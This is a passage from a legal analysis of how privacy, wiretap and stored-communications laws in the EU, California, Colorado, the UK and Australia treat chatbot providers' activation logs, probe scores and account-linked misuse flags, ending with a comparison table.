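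The right to correct could help more. A business may refuse a correction if the disputed information is "more likely than not accurate", considering all the circumstances. In the earlier example, only 84 of 184 flags (about 46%) were correct, even after a second automated check. A provider with those error rates could not refuse a correction based on the flag alone. It would have to look at the conversation, which it may already have deleted.

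### Activations as an abstract digital format

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) amended the CCPA to list forms that personal information can take. The list includes paper, ordinary digital files and "abstract digital formats", which include compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information.

An earlier version of California's AB 1008 named the weights of neural networks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values containing no personal data, and that companies could not search them or delete one person's details from them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that a language model is a form of compression. She argued that a company could use one to compress personal information and send it to a buyer, and that the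 law should treat this like sending a compressed spreadsheet. She still agreed to replace "model weights" with wording about AI systems.

The compression argument applies better to activation logs than to weights, because someone with the model can often turn a log back into text. The industry's practical objection is also weaker for logs, since a provider that stores activations by conversation can find and delete a particular user's data. An activation log is not an AI system, but the formats listed in the bill are only examples, and a log closely resembles a compressed or encrypted file.

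Even under the amendment, a log counts as personal information only if the business can link it to someone. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the bill leaves ambiguities about how privacy rights apply to language models. A memo from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) describes the bill as underscoring that personal information can exist in various formats, which suggests that the bill clarifies existing law more than it creates a new rule.

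In California, a log stripped of account names counts as deidentified only if it cannot reasonably be used to infer information about a particular person or otherwise be linked to them. The provider must also publicly promise not to reidentify anyone and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. An auditor who receives the log must therefore promise not to identify users, a promise that may carry little weight under EU law.

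### Automated decisions and risk assessments

California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and cover only "significant decisions", meaning those about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. They probably do not apply if software closes someone's personal chatbot account after several flags, however much the person relied on the account. But they would apply if an employer's software automatically suspended the security analyst from the earlier example for asking too many questions about hacking.

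In that case, the employer would have to tell the analyst about the system beforehand and explain its logic on request. It would also have to let the analyst opt out or appeal to a human with authority to change the decision. A manager who approved every suspension without understanding the score would not count as human involvement.

The duty to assess risks covers more cases. A business must assess the risks before it processes sensitive personal information, so a provider that runs a distress probe would probably need to do so. An employer that systematically monitored its staff's chatbot use to estimate their reliability or performance probably would too. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before the rules took effect.

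The assessment must state how long the business will keep each category of information and why it processes that information. "Security purposes" is too vague a reason. A provider would need to write something more like "to detect attempts to obtain malware across several conversations", which would make it easier to question why it keeps a score for seven years. The agency can require the business to submit the full report within 30 days, but users have no right to see it.

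### Exceptions for security and trade secrets

A company that explains an automated decision may leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken its defences against malicious or illegal acts. It may also refuse to delete information it reasonably needs for security. Both exceptions would help a provider keep a probe's threshold from attackers.

The regulation on the right to know has no equally explicit security exception, so a provider would find it harder to hide the score. Bonta and Lee take a similar view of trade secrets. A company may protect the algorithm that produces its inferences, but it must disclose the result for each person unless it can prove, not merely assert, that the result is itself a trade secret. A provider could therefore keep a probe's weights secret but, without that proof, would have to disclose the score of 0.93.

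A provider might instead argue that it need not search its activation log. The regulations allow this only if the data are not reasonably searchable, the business keeps them solely for legal or compliance purposes, and it does not sell them or use them commercially. It must also tell the user which kinds of records it did not search. A provider that used the log to train better probes would probably fail the requirement to keep the data solely for legal or compliance purposes.

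The security exceptions also have limits. In one example from the regulations, a business scans employees' outgoing emails to stop leaks of sensitive information. Employees cannot block that scan by invoking their right to limit the use of sensitive information, but the exception does not cover scanning the emails for another reason. By the same logic, a provider could not rely on a security exception to use its misuse scores for marketing.

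### Why neural data laws do not cover a model

Several US states now protect "neural data". California defines it as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. This definition does not cover a language model's activations, because the model has no nervous system and typing a question to it does not measure the activity of the user's nervous system.

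US states define neural data differently. Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) notes that California's law excludes inferred data, while Colorado's has no such wording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* explains that Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system but does not explicitly exclude inferences. Even the broader definitions require a measurement of a human body, so none covers an activation computed from typed text.

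A brain implant that let someone write to a chatbot by thought would be a harder case. The implant's signals would be neural data. If the model processed those signals directly, its activations might also count as neural data, at least in a state whose definition does not exclude inferred data.

Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes further bills, proposed in Illinois and Vermont in 2026, that would let individuals sue over the misuse of neural data. Extending such laws to language models would require a new definition, because the current ones depend on measuring a person's nervous system. A legislature could protect activation logs more simply by naming them in its general privacy law, as California did with compressed files.

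Colorado has a rule that fits probes much better. Regulations under its privacy act cover "sensitive data inferences", such as a company's estimate of someone's health, religion or sexual orientation from other data. The company normally needs consent to make them. For people over 13, it doesn't need consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person, it deletes the inference within 24 hours, and it doesn't share the inference or use it for anything else. A chatbot company could probably use a distress score to add a helpline number and then delete the score, but it could not keep the score with the account for a year without consent or another exception.

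### Whether a provider can wiretap its own chatbot

US federal law prohibits intercepting electronic communications, but it generally allows a party to a communication to intercept it. A person who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's system, so OpenAI is almost certainly a party. The main exception is when a party intercepts the message to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretap law, also exempts the parties to a communication. A federal appeals court applied this exemption to the pizza chain Papa John's, holding that the company was not liable for eavesdropping on its own communications with visitors to its website. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2023) found that courts had dismissed the vast majority of that year's reported claims about website chats, most commonly because of this exemption.

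The position is less clear when a business customer stands between the user and the provider. If a patient writes to a clinic's symptom checker, the clinic is a party, but the company that runs the model might be an outsider listening in. California's federal judges have used two tests to decide:

- Under the extension test, the provider is merely the clinic's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes.
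- Under the capability test, it is enough that the provider *could* use the conversation for its own purposes.

Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in a case about an AI assistant that took pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). A caller alleged that the assistant's maker, ConverseNow, could use calls to improve its products. Another judge let a claim proceed against Google over an AI service for call centres, although Google said it had not trained its model on the calls (Mondaq's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims*).

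California's privacy regulations allow a service provider to use a client's data to improve its service or detect malicious activity, even if the contract mentions neither purpose. But under the capability test in the state's wiretap law, that same freedom could help to make the provider an eavesdropper. The clinic's provider would be safer if its contract ruled out other uses and a notice told patients about the monitoring.

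Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) notes that people can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving they lost anything. For 10,000 patients with one violation each, the minimum would total $50 million.

Section 631 covers reading a message while it is "in transit", so timing also matters. Crowell & Moring's *Appellate Guidance Needed on California Chatbot Litigation* explains that Judge Charles Breyer ruled for the insurer Prudential because nothing showed that the software on its website had read messages in transit. A vendor that analyses stored transcripts could use the same defence. A provider whose probe scores each token before the reply goes out would find that harder, although it could argue that the message had arrived once it reached the model.

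In 2026 Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss wiretap claims against Otter.ai, which makes software that transcribes meetings. Courts are considering similar claims about ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok (Dinzeo, 2026, *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*). Holland & Knight (2026) describe this litigation as still at an early stage. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, judges ask only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened, so the rulings against ConverseNow, Google and Otter.ai do not establish that any of them eavesdropped.

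AI vendors have fared better under federal law. *Lisota v. Heartland* (2026) concerned an AI tool that analysed calls to dental practices. Inside Class Actions reports that the court applied an exception for equipment used in the ordinary course of business. The judge regarded the automated analysis as part of the phone service, and refining the AI with call data as at least incidental to that service. A provider could make the same argument for a probe that detects misuse, and the argument would be stronger there than for a probe that estimates users' ages for advertisers.

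### How the government can obtain stored records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets different requirements for investigators depending on the records they seek. They can get a customer's name, payment details and connection times with a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval. They need a court order based on "specific and articulable facts" for most other customer records, and generally a warrant for the contents of messages. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email even where the act does not.

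Scores are hard to place in these categories. Federal law defines contents as information concerning the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. An activation log probably qualifies, since investigators with access to the model could recover the text from it. A score labelled "cyber misuse" also concerns what the message meant, so there is a good argument for requiring a warrant. The time at which a message was flagged looks more like an ordinary record.

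It is also unsettled whether the act covers chatbots. It protects data held by public services that store or process information for customers, which seems to describe chatbots. But part of that protection applies only if the provider may not access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing, and many providers' terms allow them to review conversations or train on them. Users might then have to rely on the Constitution. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a person's phone location records, even though a phone company held them. Seven years of a user's distress scores could reveal at least as much.

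California's own police face stricter rules, because a 2015 state law requires a warrant for most information about electronic communications, including metadata. Despite these protections, federal law lets a provider volunteer information in an emergency if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

### A score the user never sees

California's privacy act can still apply to a score that the provider keeps secret. Bonta and Lee observe that people almost never see the source or substance of the inferences companies make about them, and warn that wrong inferences about pregnancy or addiction can be especially painful. Users have to ask to see their scores. If the provider refuses, they can complain to the state's privacy agency or the Attorney General, but they normally cannot sue, because the act allows private lawsuits only over certain data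 breaches.

Someone who sued under another law over an inaccurate hidden flag might also have to show that it caused concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. It held that another 6,332 people had suffered no concrete harm from the same kind of alert because the agency had not sent it to anyone during the period at issue.

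A false misuse flag that stays in a provider's database resembles those 6,332 files. The user has a much stronger case for a lawsuit once the provider sends the flag to an employer or uses it to close the user's account.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's main definitions after leaving the EU, so an inference about an identifiable person is still personal data. British courts may consider newer EU rulings, such as the one on pseudonymised comments about a failed bank, but do not have to follow them.

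British guidance differs most clearly from the EU rulings on sensitive inferences. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection authority, used to consider how certain an inference was. In April 2024 it dropped that emphasis but said its underlying policy had not changed, as its *What is special category data?* explains. According to RPC's *ICO updates its guidance on AI and data protection*, the questions for an organisation using AI are whether it can infer relevant information about someone, or treats them differently because of the inference.

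Under this approach, a probe for suicidal thoughts handles special category data even if most of its flags are wrong. The earlier poisoning probe is harder to classify because the provider was not trying to find people with diabetes, although about 84% of the people it flagged had the condition. EU judges might well treat those flags as health data. In Britain, the provider would have a better argument that they are not health data, unless it began using them to identify people as diabetic or to treat them differently on that basis.

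The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and ICO's *Previously asked questions* warns that the regulator is reviewing its guidance as a result. Three of the act's changes matter for monitoring:

- An organisation can process data to detect or prevent crime without weighing its interest against the individual's, as long as the processing is necessary.
- Software may make significant decisions without a human in more situations, but the person must be able to learn of the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for special category data.
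- An organisation that receives an access request has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search.

The first change would make a cyber-misuse probe easier to justify than in the EU, though the provider would still have to show why it needed to keep every score. However, a provider that relies on this crime-prevention basis must not let software alone make a significant decision using that data. If closing a paid account counts as significant, the provider would have to involve a human or use another legal basis.

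Under the limit on searches, a provider would probably still have to find a score that it stores by account, but it might not have to reconstruct years of unlabelled activations to look for one person's words.

### Australia

Australia's Privacy Act covers false inferences more directly than the other laws do. It defines personal information as information or an opinion about an identifiable person, "whether true or not", so a provider could not argue that a flag falls outside the act because the flag is false. In 2024 guidance, the Australian privacy regulator said that a company collects personal information when it uses AI to infer it. Under that guidance, running a pregnancy probe on old activations would be a new collection with its own legal requirements, even though the user had typed nothing new.

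### The systems compared

The table covers the case in which the provider stores each activation log and score under a random code and keeps the key that links the codes to accounts.

| Legal system | Activation log | Score | Flag linked to an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Personal data for the provider | Personal data; special category data if it reveals health or religion, even with some uncertainty | Personal data; strict limits if software alone closes a paid account |
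| California privacy act | Probably personal information in an abstract digital format | Personal information that the user can see but perhaps not delete | The same, and open to correction; no automated-decision rights over a closed personal chatbot account |
| Colorado privacy act | Probably personal data | Consent or deletion within 24 hours if it infers something sensitive, with some exceptions | The same as for the score |
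| US stored-communications law, if it covers chatbots | Probably contents, so police need a warrant | Unsettled, with a good argument for a warrant | The time is probably an ordinary record; the category may be contents |
| UK | Personal data for the provider | Special category data if the provider uses it to infer something sensitive, however uncertain the result | Software may close the account if safeguards apply, but not on the crime-prevention basis |
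| Australia | Probably personal information | Personal information, whether or not it is accurate | Personal information, whether or not it is accurate |
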